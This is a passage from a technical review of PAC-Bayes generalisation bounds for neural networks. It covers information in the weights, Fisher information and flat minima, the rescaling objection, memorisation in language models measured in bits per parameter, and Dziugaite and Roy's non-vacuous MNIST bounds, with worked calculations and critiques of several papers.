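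Later work weakened the support further. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that a good theory should hold in every group of comparisons, so it scores each measure by its worst group instead of its average. No measure was robust by this standard, and averages had hidden some failures. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) again found that PAC-Bayes flatness measures were the best on average, but many of the measures it tested failed completely in at least one group. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a PAC-Bayes bound had a τ of −0.18 even on test data from the training distribution. Information in the weights can separate networks that memorise noise from networks that learn, but none of these studies shows that it reliably ranks networks trained on the same true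 labels.

### Bits per parameter in language models

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, extended the random-label idea to language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They trained small models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704, and there is no pattern to learn. The number of bits a model has memorised is the entropy of the training set minus the model's total loss on it.

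Measuring the saving in loss requires neither a prior nor a posterior. By the same argument as for random labels, this saving can't exceed the information in the weights on average, so it gives a lower bound on that information, while a KL divergence gives an upper bound.

As the training set grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits, or 2.5 nats, per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, or about 35,700 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, more evidence that file size is a poor measure of information.

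On real text, a model can reach a low loss by learning general patterns in the language, so Morris and colleagues compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. They counted a training sequence as memorised to the extent that the model gave it a higher probability than the reference did. The result depends on the choice of reference, much as the KL divergence depends on the prior. As the training set grew, memorisation first rose and then fell as the models began to generalise. Test loss got worse as the dataset's size approached the model's capacity and improved quickly beyond it. They suggest that a model without the capacity to store more individual examples has to store what the examples have in common.

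*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data experiment with a different family of models and found about 0.78 bits per parameter, rather than 3.6. Memorised information again grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Both figures measure what training stored, and a better training method might store more in the same weights.

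## Gaussian distributions, Fisher information and flat minima

If the prior and the posterior are both Gaussian, the information in the weights depends mainly on how far the trained weights are from the centre of the prior and how sharply the training loss rises when the weights change. The second factor connects the information in the weights to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 proposal that networks generalise better when training ends in a flat region of the loss.

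### The best Gaussian around a minimum

Suppose training ends at a local minimum w* of the total training loss L_D. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of L_D at w*. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue h is the curvature in that direction. Moving the weights a distance t from w* in that direction raises the loss by about ½ht². The linear term is zero because the slope at a minimum is zero.

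Take a prior with mean 0 and variance λ² for each of k weights, and a Gaussian posterior with mean w* and covariance Σ. Averaged over the posterior, the quadratic rise in the loss is ½ tr(HΣ). With the Gaussian formula for the divergence, the objective becomes

C_β ≈ L_D(w*) + ½ tr(HΣ) + (β/2) [ ‖w*‖²/λ² + tr(Σ)/λ² + k ln λ² − ln det Σ − k ].

At the best Σ the derivative is zero, which means that H + (β/λ²)I = βΣ⁻¹. Hence

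Σ* = β ( H + (β/λ²)I )⁻¹.

In a direction with curvature h the posterior variance is β/(h + β/λ²). This equals the prior variance λ² if the direction is flat, and is close to β/h if it is sharp. Writing r = hλ²/β, the direction adds

½ [ ln(1+r) − r/(1+r) ]

nats to the divergence. The whole network also pays ‖w*‖²/(2λ²) because its mean differs from the prior's. The table leaves out this cost of the mean and sets λ and β to 1.

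| Curvature | Posterior standard deviation | Cost (nats) | Cost with the 2019 paper's covariance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4.11 | 4.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 6.41 | 6.75 |

The last column differs because Achille and colleagues omit the ½ from the quadratic term. Their covariance is (β/2)(H + (β/2λ²)I)⁻¹, which is correct for a β half as large. This raises the divergence by at most ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats, per sharp direction. Their final formula for the divergence also contains −k where their proof gives −k/2. As printed, it would give −½ nat for every flat direction of a network whose weights are all zero, but a KL divergence can't be negative.

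Neither mistake would invalidate a PAC-Bayes bound. The theorem holds for every posterior, so a poorly chosen covariance only loosens the bound, as long as one calculates the exact divergence for that covariance and measures the training error using weights drawn from the same posterior.

The quadratic approximation is a bigger concern. Achille and colleagues justify it by taking β small, which keeps the posterior close to w*. This works in directions with positive curvature, but in a perfectly flat direction the variance stays at λ² for any β. The posterior then reaches far from w*, where the loss may no longer be flat. Sharp directions cause a different problem, because each one raises the expected total loss by about β/2. At β = 1, a million of them would add half a million nats, more than four times the information in the CIFAR-10 labels.

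### From curvature to Fisher information

For a small change δ in the weights, the Fisher information matrix, F, gives the average change in the network's predictions:

average over inputs of KL( p_w(y|x) ‖ p_(w+δ)(y|x) ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

(Achille and colleagues also omit this ½.) For example, suppose a two-class model has a single weight w and gives the first class probability p = 1/(1+e^(−w)). Its Fisher information is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at w = 0. Moving w to 0.1 changes the probability from 50% to 52.5%, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.00125 nats, as the formula predicts.

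F is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of ln p_w(y|x) with respect to the weights. The average is over inputs x and over labels y drawn from the network's predictions, so the true labels affect F only through the trained weights.

The Hessian H of the average training loss is the sum of F and a remainder, which multiplies the error in each output score by the curvature of that score as a function of the weights. Achille and colleagues argue that in a well-trained network nearly all the errors are close to zero, so F can replace H. Their objective uses the total loss rather than the average, so one has to multiply F by the number of examples N before putting it into the formula for Σ*. For 50,000 images, this factor adds about 5.4 nats to the KL divergence for each sharp direction.

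The other qualification is that F also shrinks as the errors shrink. If a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the squared slope of the score has a weight of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 in F, and the score's curvature has a weight of 0.01 in the remainder. Confident, correct predictions therefore make both terms small, but they don't make the remainder small relative to F. The replacement is safe if the scores are nearly linear in the weights, or if both terms are negligible next to the prior's contribution β/λ².

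F is also more practical to use throughout training than H, because it never has negative eigenvalues. Before training reaches a minimum, H can have them, and under the quadratic approximation the loss would then fall without limit as the posterior widens. When Achille and colleagues tracked ln det F for a three-layer network learning to separate points in a plane, it grew as the boundary between the classes became more complicated, with small bumps as the network learned new features.

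### Why noisy training might lower the information

Under a Gaussian prior, the divergence is usually much larger than the mutual information I(w;D), which is the average divergence under the best possible prior. Achille and colleagues therefore think a bound computed from the Fisher matrix is likely to be vacuous. But they argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the Fisher information without being designed to, and that this also lowers the mutual information.

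The argument starts from the noise that random batches introduce into SGD. The noise level, or temperature T, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The Eyring–Kramers law, from the study of noisy physical systems, gives the average time that such a process takes to escape from a minimum. In the version that Achille and colleagues use, the time depends on a "free energy",

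L_D(w) + (T/2) ln det F(w).

If two minima have the same curvature except in one direction, where one has 100 times the curvature of the other, the extra curvature raises the sharper minimum's free energy by (T/2) ln 100, or about 2.3T. The process therefore favours the flatter minimum unless the sharper one's training loss is lower by more than 2.3T. Flatness matters more at higher temperatures.

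The law assumes very small steps and noise of equal strength in all directions. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in SGD is far from equal, and cite later work that extends the result. They rely only on the tendency towards flatter minima, not on the escape times. The formula also needs some added curvature, such as the prior's β/λ², because any change to the weights that leaves the predictions exactly the same gives F a zero eigenvalue. The determinant of F is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

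To get from Fisher information to mutual information, they describe each dataset by k adjustable numbers and ask how the trained weights w* respond to them. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of w* with respect to those numbers. With a posterior of covariance βF⁻¹, the approximation is

I(w;D) ≈ H(D) − E_D[ ½ ln( (2πeβ)^k / det(JᵀFJ) ) ],

where H(D) is the entropy of the dataset. (The paper prints β in place of β^k.) The mutual information falls if F is smaller, because the posterior is then wider. It also falls if J is smaller, which means that training is more stable: changing the data moves the final weights less.

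The derivation assumes that F hardly varies between similar datasets and that the dataset could almost be identified from the weights. The second assumption is awkward for a theory of generalisation, as the earlier example of averaging 100 numbers shows. If we describe each dataset by its average, which has variance 0.01, and the posterior variance is s², the approximation gives ½ ln(0.01/s²), while the exact mutual information is ½ ln(1 + 0.01/s²).

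| Posterior variance | Approximate information (nats) | Exact information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | −1.15 | 0.05 |

The approximation is accurate when the weights reveal the dataset precisely, but fails when they reveal little about it, which is the case that should guarantee good generalisation. In this example, the approximation still gives the correct direction of change.

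Achille and colleagues illustrated stability with a convolutional network trained first on the digits 2 to 9 and then to distinguish 0 from 1. They repeated the second stage from the same starting point and random seed, but with one training image replaced. The final weights of the two runs were close together compared with the distance over which the loss rises noticeably, which suggests that the network had not memorised the replaced image. They replaced only one image in an easy task, so the result doesn't show how far the weights would move for other images.

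### The toy regression and ResNet-18

Since nobody can compute the mutual information of a large network, Achille and colleagues tested the argument on a model small enough to train on many datasets. Each dataset had 100 numbers drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, whose mean was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The model estimated the mean by minimising the average squared error. Its estimate was a fixed, wavy function of its one parameter θ, so several values of θ gave the same estimate. These equivalent minima were sharper near θ = 0.

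With smaller batches, SGD ended more often at the flatter minima, away from zero. The log-determinant of the Fisher information and the mutual information both fell, following a similar pattern. Both were highest with a batch of all 100 numbers, which is ordinary gradient descent without noise.

This toy model produced the two figures given earlier, about 4 nats of mutual information and 4,000 to 5,000 nats under the best Gaussian prior. The smaller figure is plausible because locating a mean between −1 and 1 to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1.6 nats, and the choice among equivalent minima can add a few more. The experiment supports the claim that noise lowers both quantities, at least in a model built to have both sharp and flat solutions.

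For a more realistic test, they trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. After 30 passes through the data, the trace of the Fisher matrix (the sum of its eigenvalues) was much lower in networks trained with small batches. It was also lower when they trained on only some of the ten classes, as one would expect if an easier task needs less information.

Both results agree with the theory but have other possible explanations. In 30 passes through the data, a smaller batch size means more training steps, and fitting the data more confidently is enough to lower a network's Fisher information. Removing classes also removes images. The trace is also only a rough guide to the divergence, which depends on the logarithm of each eigenvalue. At λ = β = 1, two directions with curvatures of 10,000 and 100 contribute 5.9 nats to the divergence, while two with curvatures of 5,050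 each have the same trace but contribute 7.5 nats.

Achille and Soatto also use the information in the weights to explain why networks learn to ignore irrelevant features of an image, such as the lighting. They call a feature a nuisance if it affects the input but is independent of the label. In 2018 they proved that if a layer's output z keeps everything about the input x that helps to predict the label y, then its information about any nuisance is at most I(z;x) − I(x;y). Reducing the information z retains about the input therefore lowers this limit. In practice, one can often reconstruct much of the original image from a late layer, which seems to contradict this explanation. Achille and colleagues therefore count only the "effective" information, which remains when one adds as much noise to the weights as the Gaussian posterior allows. A flatter minimum allows more noise, which hides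 more of the input. Their proof uses first-order approximations for small β. It shows that the network doesn't rely on the nuisance, but the layer may still contain it.

### The rescaling objection

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this symmetry in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) to show that most definitions of flatness can't explain generalisation by themselves.

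Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing weights by α reduces the curvature in the incoming weights by a factor of α² and increases the curvature in the outgoing weights by the same factor. This rescaling can therefore make the largest eigenvalue at any minimum with some curvature arbitrarily large. In networks with several layers, it can make many eigenvalues large at the same time. The rescaled network computes the same function, so it has the same test error.

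Other definitions fail in different ways. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured the size of the connected region in which the loss stays low. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues proved that this region has infinite volume around every minimum, so the measure can't rank them. A third definition takes the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. One can shrink a layer until that distance is enough to set all its weights to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues did not find a similar problem when the search is limited to a random subspace.

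They also considered arbitrary changes of coordinates, which can make a chosen minimum sharper or flatter. For example, weight normalisation, a common training method, stores each weight vector as a length and a direction. Rescaling the vector that gives the direction changes the curvature but not the function. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

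The KL divergence avoids part of the problem. Dinh and colleagues note that it does not depend on the choice of coordinates, since a change of coordinates transforms both P and Q. A prior also removes the infinite volumes. If Q is the prior restricted to a region of low loss, the divergence is −ln of the region's prior probability, regardless of the region's volume.

But rescaling a trained network changes Q while P stays fixed. For example, if a network has one hidden unit whose two weights both have posterior mean 1 and variance 0.01, the divergence from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 is 4.6 nats. Rescaling by α = 10 changes the means to 10 and 0.1 and the variances to 1 and 0.0001, which raises the divergence to 54 nats. At α = 100 it is about 5,050 nats. The stochastic network makes the same predictions in all three cases.

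Achille and Soatto had shown that a flat minimum has low information in the weights. They replied to Dinh and colleagues that low information need not imply flatness, so a sharp minimum that generalises well is not a counterexample. This is a sound answer to the claim that good networks can be sharp. However, the divergence calculated with a Gaussian posterior still depends on which copy of the network training happened to find, and for a sharp copy it can be thousands of nats.

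### Minimising over rescaled copies

The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior at once, so we can rescale Q after training and put the version with the smallest divergence into the bound. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) developed an algorithm for this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*. In the example above, it would bring the divergence back down from 54 nats to 4.6.

The algorithm gives each hidden unit its own scale factor and adjusts the factors one at a time, using an explicit formula for the best value of one factor when the others are held fixed. Rouchouse and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian priors centred at zero, the divergence is strictly convex in the logarithms of the factors. There is therefore a single best rescaling, and the updates converge to it from any starting point. Rescaling the prior as well gives no improvement, because only the scale of Q relative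 to P matters.

They tested fully connected networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights on 55,000 MNIST images, and a convolutional network with about 5.2 million weights on CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks had a mean test accuracy of 97.5%, and the CIFAR-10 network reached 86%. All the posteriors were Gaussians centred on the trained weights, with the same width for every weight. Rescaling typically cut the divergence to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, as expected when the penalty grows with the square root of the divergence. Some error bounds fell from above 100% to below it, but with ten classes a bound must be under 90% to beat random guessing.

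Dinh and colleagues' objection therefore matters for ordinary networks as well as deliberately distorted copies. A divergence calculated from the weights as training left them was about four times larger than necessary.

The divergence can be reduced further than rescaling by fixed factors allows. Ideally, one would use the divergence between the distributions of functions that P and Q produce, which is never larger than the divergence between the weight distributions. Rouchouse and colleagues proved that a PAC-Bayes bound also holds for an intermediate description of the network, which uses the products of weights along each path from input to output and the signs of the weights. Rescaling doesn't change this description. However, products of Gaussian weights aren't Gaussian, and paths that share weights aren't independent, so nobody has a practical way to compute the divergence for this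 description.

### Bounds from the curvature spectrum

The divergence per direction suggests that a network with a million weights could have a small total divergence if the loss is nearly flat in most directions. Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, found this kind of structure in trained networks. After a sharp initial drop, the eigenvalues of both the Hessian and the Fisher matrix were spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. They call such a spectrum "sloppy", because the weights can change a lot along directions with small eigenvalues without affecting the loss.

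They used the Hessian's spectrum to calculate a PAC-Bayes bound from a formula, without optimising a posterior numerically. The prior has variance 1/ε for each weight, and the posterior is centred on the trained weights. The network's "effective dimensionality" is the number of eigenvalues of the average loss's Hessian with absolute value at least ε/(2(n−1)), where n is the number of training examples. If β is ½, the training data constrain a direction at this threshold about as strongly as the prior does, so r is 1 in the formula derived above and the direction adds only 0.10 nats to the KL divergence.

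For a fully connected MNIST network with two layers of 600 units and about 0.8 million weights, the effective dimensionality was about 2,500, or 0.3% of the number of weights. The bound on test error was 32%, which is below the error rate of uniform guessing even for two classes. Yang and colleagues used the square-root form of the bound, so if all 60,000 MNIST training images counted towards n, their divergence was at most about 12,300 nats, or 0.015 nats per weight. The bound is still loose, because ordinary networks of this kind misclassify only a few percent of MNIST images.

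Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, restate the formula with three components. One is a sum of logarithms of the large eigenvalues, another measures how quickly the remaining eigenvalues decay, and the third is the squared distance between the trained weights and the centre of the prior. A flat spectrum doesn't reduce the third component, so a network whose weights move far during training can have a large divergence even if it ends in a very flat region. The restatement also drops the square root, which tightens the bound whenever the divergence is below half the number of examples, although the paper describes this as loosening it. With a divergence of 100 nats and 10,000 examples, the penalty falls from about 7% to 1%, so one can't treat the simplified formula as a guarantee.

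Chen and colleagues also estimated a network's effective size from how quickly the test loss falls as the training set grows, which doesn't require the Hessian. For a quadratic loss with K directions that aren't flat, their measure equals K/2. It was 609 ± 560 for an MNIST network with 78,902 weights, and 5,805 ± 1,145 for a CIFAR-10 network with 298,542. The uncertainty is large, especially on MNIST, but both estimates are at most a few per cent of the number of weights.

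One can also use the eigenvectors of the Hessian as a starting point for numerical optimisation. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) aligned Gaussian posteriors with approximate eigenvectors for each layer, to tighten the bounds from Dziugaite and Roy's method.

Yang and colleagues attribute the sloppy spectrum to the training inputs. The correlation matrix of typical image datasets has a spectrum of the same shape, and they proved that the trace of this matrix limits the traces of the Hessian and the Fisher matrix, up to a factor that depends on the sizes of the weights. Networks trained on artificial inputs without a sloppy spectrum lacked this structure and generalised poorly. In *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, Mao (2025) treats the non-vacuous bounds as support for the hypothesis that sloppy inputs help networks generalise.

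The inputs can't be the whole explanation, because the random-label experiments used ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The images' correlation matrix was the same as with the true labels, but the networks did no better than chance on new images. If the sloppy spectrum helps, it does so only when the labels depend on the images in a way the network can learn with a small KL divergence from the prior.

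## Dziugaite and Roy's bound for networks with more weights than data

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy calculated what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for modern neural networks with many more weights than training examples. The networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights and learned from 55,000 images. The bounds on their test error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the measured error was about 3%. They used the PAC-Bayes bound as a training objective to find a good posterior.

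### A precursor with two hidden units

Langford and Caruana (2001) had already applied a PAC-Bayes bound to neural networks in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, but their networks had only two hidden units and were trained on only a few hundred examples. They trained a network in the usual way, then changed one weight at a time to find how far it could move before the training error rose by more than about 1%. The posterior was a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with more variance for weights that tolerated larger changes. The prior was a Gaussian centred on zero.

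This doesn't work for large networks, because changing one weight among a million hardly affects the predictions. Almost every weight then seems unimportant, although changing all of them by the same amount might ruin the network. Dziugaite and Roy therefore used gradient descent to adjust all the means and variances together.

### A prior centred on the starting weights

Their task was a two-class version of MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, so guessing is wrong half the time. The networks were fully connected, with one to three hidden layers. After ordinary training they made almost no mistakes on the training images and had test errors of 1.3% to 1.8%.

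The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights rather than on zero, with the same variance λ for every weight. This centre is allowed because the initial weights don't depend on the data.

Centring the prior on the starting weights instead of on zero greatly reduces the divergence, because only the weights' movement during training then counts towards it. In the network with 600 hidden units, the starting weights had a standard deviation of about 0.035. If the prior had mean zero and a variance of e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025, the starting weights alone would add about 118,000 nats to the divergence. That is about three times the information in the training labels, which is 55,000 × ln 2, or about 38,000 nats.

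Dziugaite and Roy use symmetry to explain why they centre the prior on the network's random starting weights. Reordering the 600 hidden units doesn't change what the network computes, so every network has 600! equivalent copies. Under a prior that gives every copy the same density, spreading the posterior evenly over the copies could lower the divergence by up to ln 600!, or about 3,240 nats, but the divergence of such a mixture is impractical to compute. The starting weights already favour one ordering, and training is unlikely to undo it, so centring the prior there avoids much of the problem.

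No single value of λ suits every network, and the theorem doesn't allow one to fit λ to the data for free. Following Langford and Caruana, they used a union bound over a list of values fixed in advance:

λ = 0.1 × e^(−j/100), for j = 1, 2, 3, ...

Neighbouring values on the list differ by 1%. The j-th value gets a share 6/(π²j²) of the permitted failure probability δ, and these shares add up to one. The variance e⁻⁶ is close to the 370th value, so choosing it adds ln(π² × 370²/6), or 12.3 nats, to the penalty. Hinton and van Camp's adjustable prior lacked a correction of this kind, which adds very little to the penalty.

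### Minimising the bound

The posterior was a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight and no correlations between weights. The search started from the trained weights and repeated four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to every weight, using its current variance.
2. Calculate the loss of the noisy network on the training images. The loss is the two-class cross-entropy divided by ln 2, which is never smaller than the 0–1 loss.
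3. Add the penalty from the square-root form of the bound.
4. Adjust the means, the variances and λ to reduce the total.

Dziugaite and Roy used the square-root form here because the binary KL inverse is almost flat when the bound is close to 100%, which leaves gradient descent with very small gradients.

After 200,000 repetitions, Dziugaite and Roy rounded λ to a value on the list and drew 150,000 sets of weights from the posterior to estimate its training error. An allowance for sampling error added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. They then put the result into the binary KL form, using the 0–1 loss. The final bound holds with probability 96.5%, because they allowed a failure probability of 2.5% for the PAC-Bayes theorem and 1% for the sampling.

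| Hidden layers | Weights | Training error | Test error | Bound | KL divergence (nats) | Nats per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% | 5,144 | 0.011 |
| One of 1,200 | 943,000 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 17.9% | 5,977 | 0.006 |
| Two of 300 | 326,000 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 17.0% | 5,791 | 0.018 |
| Two of 600 | 832,000 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 18.6% | 6,534 | 0.008 |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% | 8,558 | 0.004 |
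| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 20.1% | 7,861 | 0.007 |
| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 11.2% | 50.3% | vacuous | 201,131 | 0.43 |

The errors in the table are those of the stochastic networks. Adding noise roughly doubled the test error of the ordinary networks.

Every bound for the true labels is well below the 50% error rate of guessing. The divergence grows slowly with the size of the network. The network with two layers of 1,200 units has more than seven times as many weights as the one with two layers of 300, but its divergence is less than 1.5 times as large.

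Other bounds did much worse on the same task. The best known upper limits on the VC dimension of these networks were between 26 and 187 million, hundreds of times the number of images. Dziugaite and Roy also tried a bound based on the sizes of the weights, which exceeded 100% before the end of the first pass through the data. They could keep it lower only by penalising large weights so strongly that the training error stayed at 20% to 30%.

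### Reproducing the 16.1%

For the first network in the table, the binary KL form needs the training error, 0.028, and the quantity

c = [ KL(Q‖P) + 2 ln(100 ln(0.1/λ)) + ln(π²N/6δ) ] / (N−1),

with N = 55,000 and δ = 0.025. The final λ isn't reported, but it hardly matters. At the starting value of e⁻⁶ the two logarithmic terms are 11.8 and 15.1 nats, so c = 5,171/54,999 = 0.0940. The bound is the largest p for which kl(0.028‖p) is at most 0.0940. At p = 0.161,

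0.028 ln(0.028/0.161) + 0.972 ln(0.972/0.839) = −0.049 + 0.143 = 0.094,

which gives the published 16.1%.

The square-root form gives 0.028 + √(0.0940/2), or 24.5%, from the same inputs. The linear form gives 24.0% at its best β, about 1.13. With either form, about a third of the bound would come from the choice of formula. Catoni's form with β = ½ also gives 16.1%.

Even the tightest form of the bound has a penalty of 13.3 percentage points, while the stochastic network's actual generalisation gap is about 0.6 points. With the same training error, a bound of 5% would require a divergence of about 300 nats, and a bound of 3.4%, the measured test error, would require about 5 nats. Holding out a small part of the training data as a test set gives much tighter bounds, which Dziugaite and Roy report were consistently around 3%. Their own bound is therefore of little use for estimating a network's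 error when test data are available. It is interesting because it uses only the training data and shows that the solution's low divergence from the starting point is enough to guarantee better performance than guessing.

### The run on random labels

With random labels, the square-root penalty alone is 135%, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is the correct result, since the network does no better than chance on new images. The architecture and images are the same as in the first row, so the increase in KL divergence from 5,144 to 201,131 nats comes from the labels.

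The larger figure is more than the network had to store. The random labels contain 38,000 nats in total, and the stochastic network gets 11.2% of them wrong. By the earlier memorisation argument, a network with that error rate needs at least 18,800 nats on average, which is less than a tenth of the measured divergence.

The search also missed a solution with a much lower bound. A posterior equal to the prior would have zero divergence and a training error of 50%, giving a bound of about 52%. Dziugaite and Roy note that the training error should ideally have risen to nearly 50%, but gradient descent started from weights that had memorised the labels and did not raise the error that far. The divergences for the true labels may also be higher than necessary, but the experiment does not show by how much.

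### The relation to Achille and Soatto's measure

The 5,144 nats are an estimate of the information in the weights as Achille and Soatto define it. Their objective adds the divergence to the loss with a fixed coefficient β, while Dziugaite and Roy add the square root of the divergence. A square-root curve lies below its tangents, so for a given prior, a posterior that minimises Dziugaite and Roy's objective also minimises Achille and Soatto's if β equals the slope of the curve at that posterior's divergence.

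For the network with 600 units, one more nat of divergence raises the penalty by about 0.000021. Multiplying this increase by 55,000 examples and by ln 2, to undo the scaling of the loss, gives β ≈ 0.8. If the search had converged, the information in the weights at that β would be 5,144 nats, with posteriors restricted to independent Gaussian weights.

Dziugaite and Roy needed to compute a useful numerical bound, so their prior had to have a finite total probability, and whether the bound was useful depended on the centre and width they chose for it. Achille and Soatto could use a prior with infinite total probability in their random-label experiments because they were not trying to compute a useful bound.

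### What the learned variances contribute

The wide posteriors might seem to be evidence for flat minima. Pitas (2019) tested how much flatness contributes in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*. "Mean-field" means treating the weights as independent.

Pitas trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the original ten classes and with the classes merged into five or two. The posterior stayed centred on the trained weights, so that any improvement would come from the variances. There were three combinations:

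- a prior centred on zero, and a posterior with the same variance for every weight
- a prior centred on the starting weights, with the same kind of posterior
- a prior centred on the starting weights, and a separately learned variance for each weight.

On MNIST, moving the centre of the prior made the bound non-vacuous. Learning separate variances then tightened it little, if at all. On CIFAR-10, every combination Pitas tried gave a vacuous bound.

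In the second combination the prior and the posterior have the same variance λ, so the divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2λ), where w₀ is the vector of starting weights. Flatness still matters insofar as the network has to tolerate noise of variance λ, but differences in flatness between individual weights seem to matter much less than how far the weights have moved.

Part of this may be a failure of the search. When Pitas replaced the learned variances with values calculated from the curvature of the loss, the MNIST bounds improved by 5–10%. Fitting the prior's variances to the data as well gave another 5–10%. The theorem doesn't permit fitting the prior this way, but the improvement indicates what a better prior might achieve. Even then, the MNIST bounds were far from tight and the CIFAR-10 bounds were vacuous.

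Allowing correlations between the weights of each unit helped more. At low to medium training error, this improved the MNIST bounds by 8.2% with ten classes, 7.5% with five and 4.4% with two, even compared with independent weights under the illegitimately fitted prior. Assuming independence loosens the bound because two weights can compensate for each other. If the loss depends only on their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, but a posterior with independent weights still has to be narrow in both.

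Unlike Pitas, Dziugaite and Roy also let the posterior's mean move away from the trained weights in their original search, and they found this necessary to get bounds as tight as theirs.

### Certifying the original network

The 16.1% bound therefore applies to a network that differs from the trained one because it draws new weights for every prediction and because the search has shifted its mean weights. To gauge the shift, Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 sets of weights from each posterior and compared their distances from the mean with that of the originally trained weights, in units of the posterior's own widths. For networks trained on true labels, the originally trained weights were closer to the mean than any of the draws. This is a weak test, because in hundreds of thousands of dimensions practically every draw is at about the same large distance from the mean.

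A vote among many draws has an error of at most twice the bound, or 32.2%, but the bound gives no comparable guarantee for the trained network itself. One way to get such a guarantee is to show that the noise doesn't change the network's predictions. If the noise changes the output scores by less than the margin by which the top class wins, the noisy and noise-free networks choose the same class. This can be checked on the training images, but for the guarantee it must also hold on new images. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 paper by Nagarajan and Kolter that derives PAC-Bayes bounds for deterministic networks from this kind of resilience to noise.

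Nagarajan and Kolter's other result from that year, about penalties that cover a whole set of weights, may limit such attempts. Pitas takes it to apply to PAC-Bayes bounds converted to deterministic networks, but not to the original stochastic bounds, and considers even the deterministic case unsettled.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report bounds for 30 trained ImageNet networks exactly as their developers released them. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and calculate a penalty from the number of training images in each region. The bounds range from 40% to 56% when the regions are placed randomly, and are about 10 percentage points lower when the regions are based on the validation images.

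These bounds can't be correct as stated. With the random regions, the penalty is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks, because it depends on the images and not on the network or the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on random ImageNet labels and got a training error of 4.8%. The formula would put that network's test error below 41.5% with 95% confidence, but its actual test error was 99.9%.

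The mistake is in the step of the proof that replaces the trained network with a fixed one. Than and Phan average over the training examples in each region as though they were fresh draws, but they aren't fresh draws conditional on the trained network, because training fitted the network to them.

### Must the divergence grow with the number of weights?

A paper from October 2026 argues that distributions over weights are the wrong place to look for a useful bound. Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, states that for a network with D weights in L layers of width W, the divergence is at least

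D(L−1) ln W + ‖w‖²/(2σ₀²) − D/2,

where σ₀² is the prior's variance. The reasoning is that each layer amplifies noise from the layers before it, so a deep network can tolerate very little noise per weight, and a narrow posterior is expensive in every one of D directions.

For the network with 600 hidden units, the formula gives a KL divergence of at least 2.8 million nats. Dziugaite and Roy measured 5,144 nats, or 0.011 nats per weight.

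The formula assumes a prior centred on zero and a posterior with one noise level for all weights, neither of which Dziugaite and Roy used. Even under those assumptions, the proof has a gap. It supposes that the weight matrices amplify their inputs by at most a constant factor, which doesn't imply its conclusion that the whole network amplifies noise by a factor of at least W^(L−1), up to a constant.

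Vashishtha's own measurements don't show the predicted effect either. The paper reports the largest noise that each of six MNIST networks could tolerate while losing at most 3% in accuracy. The standard deviation of that noise was 0.048 for all five of the larger networks, which range from 102,000 to 4.2 million weights and differ in depth.

The bounds that Vashishtha calculates from these measurements are vacuous, reaching 947% for the largest network, because the prior has a standard deviation of 1. For each weight, reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.048 adds ln(1/0.048) − ½, or about 2.5 nats, to the KL divergence. If the prior also had a standard deviation of 0.048, this term would be zero and only the distance term would remain, as in the second of Pitas's combinations. The prior in the 2017 experiment started with almost the same standard deviation, 0.050.

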